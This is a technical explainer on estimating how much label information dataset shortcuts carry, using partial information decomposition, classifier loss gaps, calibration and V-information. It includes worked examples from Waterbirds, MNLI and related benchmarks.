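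Researchers disagree about whether independent features can carry redundant information. Suppose a website labels a restaurant "recommended" only if the food and the service are both good, and each is good half the time, independently of the other. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives 0.216 nats of redundant information, 0.347 nats of synergistic information and no unique information. Food and service are equally informative about the label, so neither is more useful than the other for any decision that depends on the label, even though they are separate facts. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) presents another example in which this measure gives two sources no unique information, although intuitively each should have some. Three other measures count all the information each source provides in that example as unique.

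The 80% and 90% example is less sensitive to this choice. Bertschinger and colleagues show that their measure gives the lowest redundancy of any continuous, non-negative measure that depends only on the two pairwise relations. In this example, that lowest value is also the highest the equations allow, so all measures of that kind give the same four values.

### Unique information as a score for datasets

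In 2024, Halder and colleagues proposed measuring a dataset's spuriousness by the unique information in the spurious feature. They divide each input into a core feature, which is relevant to the task, and a spurious feature, which is not. Their score is zero if the spurious feature carries no label information, and it never exceeds the label information that the feature carries. Adding more to the core feature never raises the score. They argue that a positive score means the spurious feature is indispensable, which pushes a model to use it.

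A model can use a feature even when its unique information score is zero. If the core feature determines the label, the spurious feature adds no information and scores zero, however closely it follows the label. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, shape determined the label, so location had no unique information, but the network still learned to use location.

Halder and colleagues tested the score on images. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In Dominoes, each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck, and the task is to tell cars from trucks. Dominoes has two versions, which differ in how strongly the digit correlates with the vehicle.

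For Waterbirds, the estimator first uses a mask to separate the bird from the background. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and reconstruct it, then clusters the backgrounds and foregrounds separately. Its training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that sharpens the clusters. The estimator then counts how often each combination of background cluster, foreground cluster and label occurs, treats these frequencies as the true distribution, and solves the convex problem.

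Separately, Halder and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image classifier, and measured its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group of images where it does worst, usually a rare combination such as waterbirds on land. They compared the original datasets with balanced versions, in which all four combinations are equally common. They also made two versions with mixed backgrounds, one that joined half of one background to half of another and one that overlaid the two.

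| Dataset | Version | Unique information in background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | unbalanced | 0.167 | 29.75% |
| Waterbirds | balanced | 0.0001 | 86.60% |
| Waterbirds | joined halves | 0.00007 | 92.99% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | unbalanced | 0.173 | 90.73% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | balanced | 0.0002 | 91.42% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | joined halves | 0.000006 | 96.45% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | unbalanced | 0.562 | 79.79% |
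| Dominoes 2.0 | balanced | 0.246 | 86.94% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | joined halves | 0.000003 | 87.35% |

Within each dataset, a lower score goes with higher worst-group accuracy in every row above. The one exception among the overlaid backgrounds is in Dominoes 2.0, where the score is 0.00001 but the accuracy, 85.51%, is lower than the balanced version's. Heat maps of the trained networks show more emphasis on the background after unbalanced training and more on the foreground after balanced training.

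The score does not reliably predict worst-group accuracy across datasets. Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have nearly the same unbalanced score, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 61 points. Dominoes 2.0 has more than three times the score of Waterbirds and far higher accuracy. A likely reason is that the score does not measure how easily a network can learn each feature, and a car may be easier to tell from a truck than a waterbird from a landbird.

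Even within a dataset, it is unclear whether the decomposition is needed. In the three unbalanced datasets, unique information makes up 92% to 97% of all the information the background clusters contain about the label, so plain mutual information between background and label would have fallen by nearly the same amount after balancing.

The estimates also look unreliable. When all four combinations of digit and vehicle are equally common, the digit carries no information about the vehicle, so the score for balanced Dominoes 2.0 should be zero. The reported value is 0.246, so either the balancing did not remove the correlation or the estimate is badly wrong.

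A different problem appears in balanced Waterbirds, where the clusters lost most of the information that identifies the bird. A classifier that is right on at least 86.6% of every group extracts at least 0.299 nats (0.432 bits) of information about the label from the images, but the four estimated parts add up to only 0.035 (the tables give no unit). Losing information about the core feature can raise the spurious feature's unique information, because less of the spurious feature's information is then shared. If the bird itself determines the label, the true score for unbalanced Waterbirds is zero, and the estimated 0.167 comes from the clustering.

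Halder and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a dataset can greatly change the values, and that the core and spurious features are not always easy to identify. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025) revise the proposal in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*. They compare several candidate measures using examples and counterexamples, arrive at a new measure of spuriousness, and report that it agrees with worst-group accuracy across six benchmark datasets. They also use the four parts separately to predict when one feature is indispensable, when either feature is enough, and when a classifier needs both.

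### What text would require

The image experiments require a way to observe the core feature separately, which the mask provides for birds. Most text has no equivalent. For example, no mask can separate word overlap from meaning, because both depend on the same words.

Using the whole text as the core feature does not help, because the four parts then reduce to the chain-rule split and every text dataset gets a spuriousness score of zero. The shortcut is a function of the text, so it adds no information about the label once the text is known. By the equations, its unique information and the synergy are then both zero under any non-negative decomposition. All the shortcut's label information becomes redundant, and the text's unique information equals I(Y; X | X_s).

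SNLI and MNLI do have two observable parts, the premise and the hypothesis. Workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so the premise alone carries almost no label information, either unique or shared with the hypothesis. Almost all the label information in the hypothesis alone is therefore unique to it, and nearly everything the premise adds is synergy. This fits the task, which is about the relation between the two sentences. But the result is again almost the same as the chain-rule split with the hypothesis counted first.

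*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses the decomposition to find repeated steps in language models' solutions to mathematics problems. The target is the final answer, and the two sources are the current step and all the steps before it. A language model produces up to 50 variants of each solution by changing the numbers. A sentence encoder turns the current steps, previous steps and answers into vectors, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts each of these three sets into 10 clusters. The method flags a step as repetitive when redundant information sufficiently exceeds both the step's unique information and the synergy.

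On a benchmark that labels which solution steps are redundant, a classifier based on this comparison was correct 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for one based on vector similarity. The method thus detects some repetition, but the estimated sizes of the parts depend heavily on the clustering. For one step, increasing the number of clusters from 10 to 20 raised the estimated synergy from 0.118 to 0.335, although the current step's unique information remained the largest part throughout.

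More clusters preserve more of the text but leave fewer samples for each combination. With 10 clusters for each variable, there are 1,000 possible combinations, far more than 50 variants can cover, and chance patterns in such sparse counts can look like information. Venkatesh and colleagues' correction for bias in small samples applies to Gaussian variables, not to counts of clusters. A text classification dataset would provide many more samples, but the analysis would still need a representation of the task-specific part that keeps the meaning and leaves out the shortcut.

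## Estimating the split from the losses of two trained classifiers

The chain-rule split requires two entropies, H(Y | X_s) and H(Y | X). Counting labels can't give H(Y | X), because nearly every text in a dataset occurs only once, and having a single recorded label for a text would make its label look certain. Zhu and colleagues instead train two classifiers and use their held-out losses in place of the entropies. Their estimate is the loss gap, the loss of a classifier that receives only the shortcut minus the loss of one that receives the whole text.

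### The procedure

1. Turn each shortcut into a number. The punctuation feature is the share of tokens that are punctuation marks. The stopword feature is the share that are common function words, not counting negations such as *no* and *don't*. It is 8 in 14 for the MNLI pair about the facts. For datasets of sentence pairs there are also two overlap features: the number of shared tokens divided by the length of each sentence.
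2. Train the shortcut classifier on these numbers. It is a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, with the default training settings of the scikit-learn library. Try one hidden layer of 10, 30, 100 or 300 units, and two hidden layers of 10, 30 or 100 units each.
3. Fine-tune three pretrained language models on the text: BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. Use the 12-layer versions and add a classification layer. Train for three epochs (passes through the training data) with the Adam optimiser, learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00001, and batch sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16.
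4. On each side, keep the model with the lowest loss on the development set, a part of the data that the models did not train on.
5. Subtract the full-input classifier's loss from the shortcut classifier's.

| Dataset | Training texts | Development texts |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 392,700 | 9,800 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Yelp | 560,000 | 38,000 |
| Quora Question Pairs | about 323,000 | about 40,000 |

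The MNLI development texts come from the same genres as the training texts. Zhu and colleagues randomly divided the Quora pairs into 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing.

The models are chosen and scored on the same development set. The lowest of many losses is low partly by chance, so both losses come out slightly too low. The search covers up to 24 combinations of model, learning rate and batch size for the text but only seven network sizes for the shortcut, which probably raises the gap between the losses a little. With thousands of development texts, the effect should be small.

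### How classifier errors change the gap

A classifier's expected loss exceeds the conditional entropy by a KL divergence. Write KL_s for the shortcut classifier's divergence and KL_x for the full-input classifier's. Then

shortcut loss = H(Y | X_s) + KL_s

full-input loss = H(Y | X) + KL_x

loss gap = [H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X)] + KL_s − KL_x

A weak text model therefore lowers the estimate, and a weak shortcut model raises it. The two errors cancel only if they are equally large. In the earlier example with an 80% cue and a 90% task feature, the true difference is 0.248 nats, but imperfect classifiers can give very different results:

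| Shortcut classifier | Full-input classifier | Loss gap, nats |
|---|---|---|
| ideal (loss 0.500) | ideal (loss 0.252) | 0.248 |
| ideal (0.500) | uses only the task feature (0.325) | 0.175 |
| follows the cue with probability 0.95 (0.640) | ideal (0.252) | 0.388 |
| ideal (0.500) | has learned nothing (0.693) | −0.193 |

Unlike the true difference, the loss gap can be negative. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

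Zhu and colleagues give the same relation, solved for the true difference, but one subscript in their equation appears to be a misprint. The correct form is

The loss gap is the expected cross-entropy loss of the classifier trained on the shortcut features X_s minus that of the classifier trained on the full input X. The difference in conditional entropy equals this gap plus a correction for how far each classifier's predicted label distribution q is from the true distribution p: H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X) = loss gap + KL(p(Y | X) ‖ q(Y | X)) − KL(p(Y | X_s) ‖ q(Y | X_s)).

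Their version has q(Y | X_s) instead of q(Y | X) in the first divergence. If read literally, the right-hand side would equal the loss gap plus the true difference, which is about twice the correct answer.

KL_x is probably the larger error. The shortcut classifier maps at most four numbers to two or three probabilities, and it learns from tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. A researcher can also check it by dividing the feature values into bins and counting the labels in each. The full-input classifier has no such check, and a better model may always reduce its loss. The gap is therefore more likely to be too small than too large, and Zhu and colleagues recommend using the best model available. Their three models date from 2018 and 2019, so a current model would probably give larger gaps, provided its training data did not include the development texts. V-information deals with the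 estimate's dependence on the model by defining information relative to a family of models.

### The synthetic check

Zhu and colleagues leave both KL terms out of their scores, partly because of a test on artificial data. Each input was a list of 2 to 10 binary features. The label was either the sum of the features or their logical AND, which is 1 only if every feature is 1. They then added a random 0 or 1 as noise. They varied the probability of a 1 between 0.1 and 0.9 for the features and the noise.

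Once the features are known, only the noise is uncertain, so the exact conditional entropy is the entropy of the noise. If the noise equals 1 with probability 0.1, this entropy is 0.325 nats. Zhu and colleagues trained scikit-learn's default network on each dataset, and its held-out loss was within 0.04 nats of the exact value in 1,184 of 1,190 settings (99.5%). They concluded that the KL terms are about a tenth the size of the task-specific information.

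This is useful evidence about the shortcut classifier, which is the same kind of network and also receives a few numbers. But it does not limit the error of a large language model on real text, for several reasons:

- Ten binary features have only 1,024 possible combinations, so a training set can contain many of them repeatedly. Almost every text in a development set is new.
- The rules are simple, and some settings leave almost nothing to learn. With ten features that are each 1 half the time, the AND is 1 for only one input in 1,024. A network that ignored the features and learned only how common each label is would be well within 0.04 nats.
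- The check works because the true entropy is known. For real text nobody knows H(Y | X), so nobody can measure KL_x in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues also cite *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) for the claim that a difference of two cross-entropies approaches the mutual information as the amount of data grows to infinity. The theorem requires "well-formed" beliefs, meaning that the true distribution must be among those the model can represent. Nobody can verify this for BERT and film reviews. Even if the condition holds, the theorem does not give the size of the error with 25,000 reviews, because it only describes the limit of infinite data.

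### Overconfidence and calibration

Overconfidence can make KL_x very large. Suppose two labels are equally common, and a classifier is right on 90% of texts and always assigns the same probability, its confidence, to the label it chooses.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Loss, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.692 |

With a confidence of 0.999, each mistake has a loss of 6.9 nats, and the average loss is almost the same as for a coin toss (0.693). A loss gap based on this classifier would suggest that the text contains no information about the label.

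A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that large networks often become overconfident during training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident. Its loss on new examples may then rise even as its accuracy improves. In one of their image networks, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose.

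Ethayarajh and colleagues observed a similar pattern with text. They fine-tuned four language models (GPT-2 small, BERT, DistilBERT and BART) on SNLI for ten epochs and tracked the label entropy minus the test loss. The four models had similar values for the first three epochs, after which the values diverged and declined. All four were lowest at epoch 10, although test accuracy was only slightly below its peak. SNLI did not change between epochs, so the decline came entirely from growth in KL_x. A loss gap measured at epoch 10 would be too low by the amount of that growth.

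Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the decline to the models becoming less certain about correct labels long before they start to predict wrong ones. Growing confidence in wrong answers would also raise the average loss, and the curves alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Zhu and colleagues trained for three epochs on their full datasets, which is within the range where the SNLI estimates had not yet diverged. But they also suggest a way to estimate the losses of stronger models for which only accuracy is public. In their own runs, loss and accuracy fall roughly on a straight line for every dataset except IMDB, so one could extend the line to the stronger model's accuracy. This is risky because the SNLI curves show that the same model can have nearly the same accuracy at two epochs but quite different losses.

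Guo and colleagues' remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one:

q_T(y | x) = q(y | x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y′ | x)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. The value of T is the one that gives the lowest loss on held-out validation data. A value above 1 reduces confidence, and no value changes which label is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. In the table above, a temperature of about 2.1 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.90 and reduces the loss from 0.470 to 0.325 nats.

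Temperature scaling can correct only part of KL_x. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, analyse the loss as the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. The refinement error is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who sees only the classifier's output probabilities, q(X), and interprets them in the best possible way. For the full-input classifier this gives

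KL_x = calibration error + [H(Y | q(X)) − H(Y | X)].

The term in brackets is label information that the text contains but the classifier's output does not. Temperature scaling reduces the calibration error but leaves this term unchanged. For example, a classifier that uses only the 90% task feature and assigns its predictions a confidence of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is still 0.073 nats above the true conditional entropy because it does not use the cue.

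Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured calibration on two of the datasets discussed here. They grouped predictions by confidence and calculated the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The calibration errors below are averages over five training runs.

| Model and dataset | Error before scaling | Error after scaling | Temperature |
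|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 2.54 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| BERT, Quora | 2.71 | 0.97 | 1.34 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 1.93 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| RoBERTa, Quora | 2.33 | 0.88 | 1.39 |

All four temperatures are above 1, so the models were mildly overconfident. If the classifier that is right on 90% of texts needs a temperature of 1.34, its confidence is 0.95 and its excess loss is roughly 0.02 nats. Calibration may therefore be a minor source of error after ordinary fine-tuning, and the information that the model fails to use is the larger unknown. Calibration matters more after long training.

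### How much training data the estimate needs

Zhu and colleagues repeated their measurements with smaller training sets, keeping the label proportions and the development set the same. The MNLI estimate started to fluctuate at 25% of the original training data, or about 98,000 pairs. The estimates for the other three datasets stayed relatively stable down to about 5%, which is 28,000 reviews for Yelp, 16,000 pairs for Quora and 1,250 reviews for IMDB.

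Both classifiers' losses rose as the training sets shrank, and the full-input classifier's rose faster. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a rise in H(Y | X), but it was a rise in KL_x, because H(Y | X) is a property of the dataset and does not depend on how many examples a model is trained on. Their interpretation, that a model needs more data to learn the task than to learn the shortcuts, is still reasonable. It also means that an estimate from a small training set is likely to be too low.

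An estimate can be wrong even if it stays stable as the training set grows. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that BERT extracted, on average, as much label information from SNLI with 80% of the training data as with all of it. This suggests that more examples of the same kind would not help BERT much. A different model might still extract information that BERT does not extract at any training size.

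### Alternative estimators

Some methods estimate entropy without training a classifier. Nearest-neighbour estimators use the distances between data points, which are shorter where the data are denser. Zhu and colleagues tried NPEET, a program that uses this method, on random samples of 1,000 reviews each from IMDB and Yelp, 10,000 pairs from Quora and 100,000 from MNLI, with ten random seeds. The results differed significantly from the classifiers' losses, and some estimates of task-specific information were negative, so in those cases the error was larger than the quantity being estimated.

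Zhu and colleagues also object to the amount of computation. Depending on the implementation, the time grows as N log N or N², where N is the number of texts, and the faster version has to keep all the texts in memory. This is a weaker reason to reject the method than the negative values, because N log N is manageable for 400,000 texts.

Variational estimators such as MINE train a neural network to push up a lower bound on mutual information. Zhu and colleagues set these aside because they model the joint distribution p(X, Y) or the probability of a text given its label, p(X | Y), while the best text classifiers model p(Y | X). But mutual information is symmetric, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) writes it in both directions:

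I(X; Y) = E[log p(x | y) / p(x)] = E[log p(y | x) / p(y)].

Replacing the true p(y | x) in the second form with a classifier's q(y | x) gives the label entropy minus the classifier's loss. This equals I(Y; X) − KL_x, so it is also a variational lower bound. The loss gap is the difference between two such bounds, one for the text and one for the shortcut, so it is not itself a bound. In practice, training a classifier to predict two or three labels is much easier than modelling whole texts.

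The variance of MINE and similar estimators can also grow exponentially with the true mutual information, according to *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*. In the paper's experiments, existing estimators failed basic consistency tests, such as whether the information from independent sources adds up. An estimator that fails this test is poorly suited to dividing information into parts.

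Zhu and colleagues cite McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, in support of using a difference of entropies. McAllester and Stratos consider any procedure that turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information and is correct with at least 99% probability, whatever the distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, the bound it produces is at most

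2 ln N + 5 nats

with at least 96% probability. A guaranteed lower bound of hundreds of nats would therefore require an impossible number of samples.

This limit has no effect on text classification. It is 12.8 nats with 50 samples and 30.8 nats with the 404,000 Quora pairs, while the label information cannot exceed the label entropy, which is at most 1.10 nats in any of the datasets here. The theorem is relevant when both variables are complex, such as two related news articles, which McAllester and Stratos estimate to share about 120 bits.

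Their experiments support the general method. On artificial data with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, the difference of entropies gave 104.2, while the best competing estimator gave 62.0. However, they had tuned every estimator using the correct answer, which is not possible with real data. When they shuffled the news articles so that the pairs were unrelated, the method gave −2.38 bits instead of zero. The estimate can therefore be negative, though errors for classifiers should be much smaller because predicting a label is far easier than predicting an article.

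McAllester and Stratos also give an interval for a single model's loss. If the loss on any text is at most F, then with probability 1 − δ the measured loss is within

F √[ln(2/δ) / (2N)]

of the model's true expected loss, where N is the number of held-out texts. Suppose a classifier never gives any label a probability below 0.001, so that F is 6.9 nats. The 95% interval is then ±0.095 nats for MNLI's 9,800 development pairs and ±0.048 for Yelp's 38,000 reviews. These are worst-case figures for a model chosen without using those texts. They also describe only the model's expected loss, and the distance from there to the entropy is still unknown.

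### A protocol for repeating the measurement

Someone repeating the measurement could reduce several of these errors at little cost.

1. **Separate selection from scoring.** Divide the held-out texts into two halves, as Desai and Durrett did. Use one to choose models and fit temperatures, and the other only to calculate the final losses. *V-ECE* (2026) explains why this matters for calibration: a correction fitted to the same points that are used for evaluation overfits their labels. The risk is small for a single temperature but grows with more flexible corrections.

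2. **Use several seeds.** Train both classifiers at least five times with different random seeds. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, the scores of individual SNLI examples had correlations of 0.88 to 0.90 between BERT runs with different seeds. The runs thus largely agreed on which examples were hard, but a correlation does not reveal whether the average loss moved.

3. **Calibrate before choosing the epoch.** Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error reach their minimum at different points in training, so the epoch with the lowest ordinary loss is a compromise. They recommend fitting a temperature after every epoch and choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. In their experiments on images and tables of data, this usually gave a lower test loss. Apply the same procedure to the shortcut classifier where possible.

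4. **Calculate the gap text by text.** Subtract the two losses for each text and take the standard error of these differences, which is the paired method that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies to pairs of models. With ideal classifiers for the 80% cue and 90% task feature, and 10,000 texts, the paired 95% interval is 0.248 ± 0.012 nats. Treating the two losses as unrelated would give ± 0.016.

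5. **Include the seeds in the interval.** Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, introduce a method called the Multi-Bootstrap, which draws both seeds and test examples at random with replacement and recalculates the result many times. It works for any average of per-example scores, including log-probabilities. The two classifiers do not share a starting point, so draw their seeds separately but use the same texts for both.

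6. **Keep related texts together.** MNLI pairs that share a premise are not independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, resamples whole groups of related items in such cases, because treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

7. **Report the losses as well as the gap.** Give the label entropy, both losses before and after scaling, and the name of the full-input model. The interval covers variation between seeds and texts, but not the label information that the model failed to use. Readers can compare the full-input loss with that of a later model and see how much of the gap has changed for that reason.

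## Counting only the information that a given model can use

Suppose someone encrypts every review in a sentiment dataset but not the labels. Each encrypted review still corresponds to exactly one original, so the mutual information between text and label doesn't change. A reader with unlimited computing power could break the cipher and judge the review. But an ordinary classifier trained on the encrypted text would do no better than guessing. If the two labels are equally common and the reviews determine them, its loss would be 0.693 nats, and all of that would count as KL_x, the full-input classifier's error.

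*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encryption to argue that mutual information is the wrong quantity for machine learning. The paper replaces mutual information with V-information, which counts only the information that a given family of models can extract.

### Predictive families

V is a set of functions, for example all the classifiers that one can get by changing the weights of BERT. Each function f receives a text, or an empty input ∅, and returns a probability for every label. Xu and colleagues define

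H_V(Y) = inf E[−log f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log f[X](Y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where "inf" is the lowest expected loss that any function in V can reach or approach. V-information is therefore the best loss without the text minus the best loss with it.

V must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If some function in V produces a certain label distribution, V must contain another function that gives that distribution for every input. A neural network usually meets this condition because the weights on its input can be set to zero. Hewitt and colleagues give the exception of a network whose first layer mixes two inputs with fixed random weights, so it can't use one input while ignoring the other.

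Like mutual information, V-information is never negative, because a model can ignore the text, and it is zero if text and label are independent. The two quantities are equal if V contains every possible function. Adding functions to V never raises the V-entropy, with or without the text. If the original family can reproduce the label frequencies, the enlarged family therefore extracts at least as much information.

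Unlike mutual information, V-information can be high in one direction and low in the other, since some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Processing the text can also raise V-information, which is impossible for mutual information. For example, take four equally common reviews, "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". Let V be logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, with one input for the presence of "not" and another for the presence of "good". No choice of weights gives a lower loss than assigning each label a probability of 0.5, so the V-information is 0. If the product of the two inputs is added as a third, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, and the V-information rises to 0.693 nats. The product adds no new information, but it puts the existing information in a form that logistic regression can use.

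### A score for a dataset and a family together

V-information changes what counts as an error. The full-input classifier's excess loss has two parts:

KL_x = [H_V(Y | X) − H(Y | X)] + [loss − H_V(Y | X)]

The first bracket is information that even the best model in the family misses. It is an error of unknown size in an estimate of mutual information, but V-information excludes it by definition. Of the two brackets, only the second is an error in an estimate of V-information, and it measures how far the trained model falls short of the best one in its family.

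The score depends on the model as well as the dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the tweets in DWMW17, the hate speech dataset, contain 0.724 bits of label information that BERT can use. When they kept only 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, or 68%. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Data Checklist* with DistilGPT2, a small language model, and got 0.649 bits for the tweets and 0.563 bits for offensive words alone, or 87%. Both groups chose the words by hand, so part of the difference may come from the lists. Still, researchers should name the model when they report the share of a dataset's information that a shortcut supplies.

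Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the V-information computed on N examples is within

4R + 2B √[2 ln(1/δ) / N]

of the true value. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random labels. With MNLI's 392,700 training pairs, no probability below 0.001 and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.060 nats. The first term is the difficulty. It is small for simple families, but a large language model can fit random labels well, and the bound then says almost nothing. The theorem also assumes that one has found the best function for the sample. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, acknowledge that fine-tuning a large language model does not guarantee this.

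### The loss gap compares two families

Zhu and colleagues equate the two measurable terms of their formula with the V-information from X_t to Y. That can't be right, because the V-information from X_t depends on the loss of a classifier that receives X_t, and no such classifier exists. Their gap compares a perceptron that receives up to four numbers with a transformer that receives the text. Call these families U and V. Both can reproduce the label frequencies, so with ideal training

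loss gap = H_U(Y | X_s) − H_V(Y | X) = I_V(X → Y) − I_U(X_s → Y).

The gap is the difference between two V-informations, each defined for its own model family and input. This difference can be negative even with unlimited data and perfect training, although each V-information is at least zero.

For example, suppose a paraphrase dataset consists of pairs of one-word questions. Each word is "where" or "when" with equal probability, and a pair is a match if the words are the same. Let U receive the word overlap, which determines the label, so its loss is 0. Let V be logistic regression on two numbers, one for each word. This is the XOR pattern again. The text contains the overlap, but logistic regression can't compute it from these two numbers, so V's loss is 0.693 nats and the gap is −0.693.

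Transformers can compare words across two sentences, so Zhu and colleagues' models probably recover much of the overlap. All their published gaps are positive, but a positive gap can still be too small if the transformer doesn't fully extract the shortcut from the text.

### Giving the shortcut to both classifiers

Conditional V-information, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, removes this problem. With the shortcut as the baseline, it is

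I_V(X → Y | X_s) = H_V(Y | X_s) − H_V(Y | X_s, X).

Adding X_s to the last term makes no difference with true entropies, but it can make a large difference with a limited family. In the example of one-word questions, a logistic regression that receives both the overlap and the words has a loss of 0, so the conditional score is 0 instead of −0.693. The score can't be negative as long as V satisfies optional ignorance for each input separately, because the model can then ignore the text and use the best function of the shortcut alone.

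For numerical inputs, Hewitt and colleagues join the baseline and the representation into one vector and train a classifier on it. They train another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, so both classifiers have the same form. For text, Ethayarajh and colleagues join strings instead. Applied to a shortcut, their method has four steps:

1. Write the shortcut as text, for example "overlap: high".
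2. Fine-tune a language model to predict the label from this string alone.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same language model on the string followed by the full text.
4. Subtract the second model's held-out loss from the first model's.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the method to test whether offensive words in DWMW17 predict the label only because they convey negative sentiment. The words provided 0.490 bits of information about the label on their own and 0.482 bits when the model already had the sentiment, so sentiment explains very little of their predictive power.

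Hewitt and colleagues' own experiments show how much the choice between subtraction and conditioning can matter. ELMo, a language model from 2018, has a layer of fixed word vectors followed by two layers that take the context into account. They trained linear classifiers to predict each word's part of speech and used the fixed vectors as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| ELMo layer | By subtraction | By conditioning |
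|---|---|---|
| First contextual layer | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Second contextual layer | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The second layer scores 0.04 bits lower than the first under subtraction, but conditioning halves that difference. The conditional score exceeds the subtracted one by H_V(Y | representation) − H_V(Y | baseline, representation), which is the information that the fixed vectors add to the layer. Subtraction penalises the second layer for losing part-of-speech information that the fixed vectors can supply.

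The same thing can happen with a text shortcut. Zhang and colleagues studied the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where the task is to predict which of two Reddit comments got more upvotes. Using T5, a pretrained language model, they estimated that the comments contain 0.117 bits about the label and that the difference in their lengths contains 0.066 bits. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.051 bits for the rest of the text. But when T5 received the length difference both with and without the text, the text added 0.069 bits. Length and text together therefore supply 0.066 + 0.069 = 0.135 bits, more than the text alone, even though the length difference can be computed from the text. T5 apparently doesn't extract all of the length information by itself.

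That surplus of 0.018 bits is not much larger than the errors in the estimates. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the shorter comment until both had the same length. These altered comments contained 0.031 bits, and the original text added 0.073, for a total of 0.104. The total should be at least the 0.117 bits in the original text alone, because a model given both versions could ignore the altered one. Training or sampling error must account for this shortfall of at least 0.013 bits, which is more than the tolerance of 0.01 that Zhang and colleagues use to decide whether a feature contains usable information.

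### The same quantities for one example

V-information is an average, so one can also calculate it example by example. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the pointwise V-information (PVI) of a text x with label y as

PVI(x → y) = −log q(y | ∅) + log q(y | x).

Here q(y | x) comes from a model fine-tuned on texts and labels, and q(y | ∅) from a null model fine-tuned on the labels with empty texts. PVI is positive if the text raises the probability of the correct label. Averaging PVI over held-out examples gives the estimate of V-information.

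The PVI of a single example can be negative even when the model's prediction is correct. About 76% of the tweets in DWMW17 have the most common label. If a model gives that label a probability of 0.6 for a tweet that has it, the prediction is correct, but the PVI is log(0.6/0.76), or −0.24 nats. PVI also depends on the dataset the example belongs to. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" could come from a set of restaurant reviews or a set of film reviews, and would have a different PVI in each.

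The loss gap has a pointwise version too. Subtracting the PVI of the shortcut from the PVI of the text cancels the null term, provided both classifiers have the same null model, and leaves

gap(x, y) = log q(y | x) − log q(y | x_s).

The following two pairs use McCoy and colleagues' sentences about the judge and the actor. Suppose a shortcut classifier's only information about each pair is that the first sentence contains every word of the second. It has learned exactly how often such pairs are labeled entailment in MNLI's training data, so it gives entailment a probability of 0.892. A full-input classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for both pairs.

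- "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". The gap is ln(0.9/0.892), or 0.009 nats.
- "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The shortcut classifier gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.108, so the gap is ln(0.9/0.108), or 2.12 nats.

The full-input classifier is equally good on both pairs, but its advantage over the shortcut comes almost entirely from the pair where the shortcut is wrong. The dataset with an 80% cue and a 90% task feature follows the same pattern. With ideal classifiers, the values in nats are:

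| Cue | Task feature | Share of texts | PVI of text | PVI of cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72% | 0.666 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| wrong | right | 18% | 0.325 | −0.916 | 1.242 |
| right | wrong | 8% | −0.486 | 0.470 | −0.956 |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | −2.918 | −0.916 | −2.001 |
| average | | | 0.441 | 0.193 | 0.248 |

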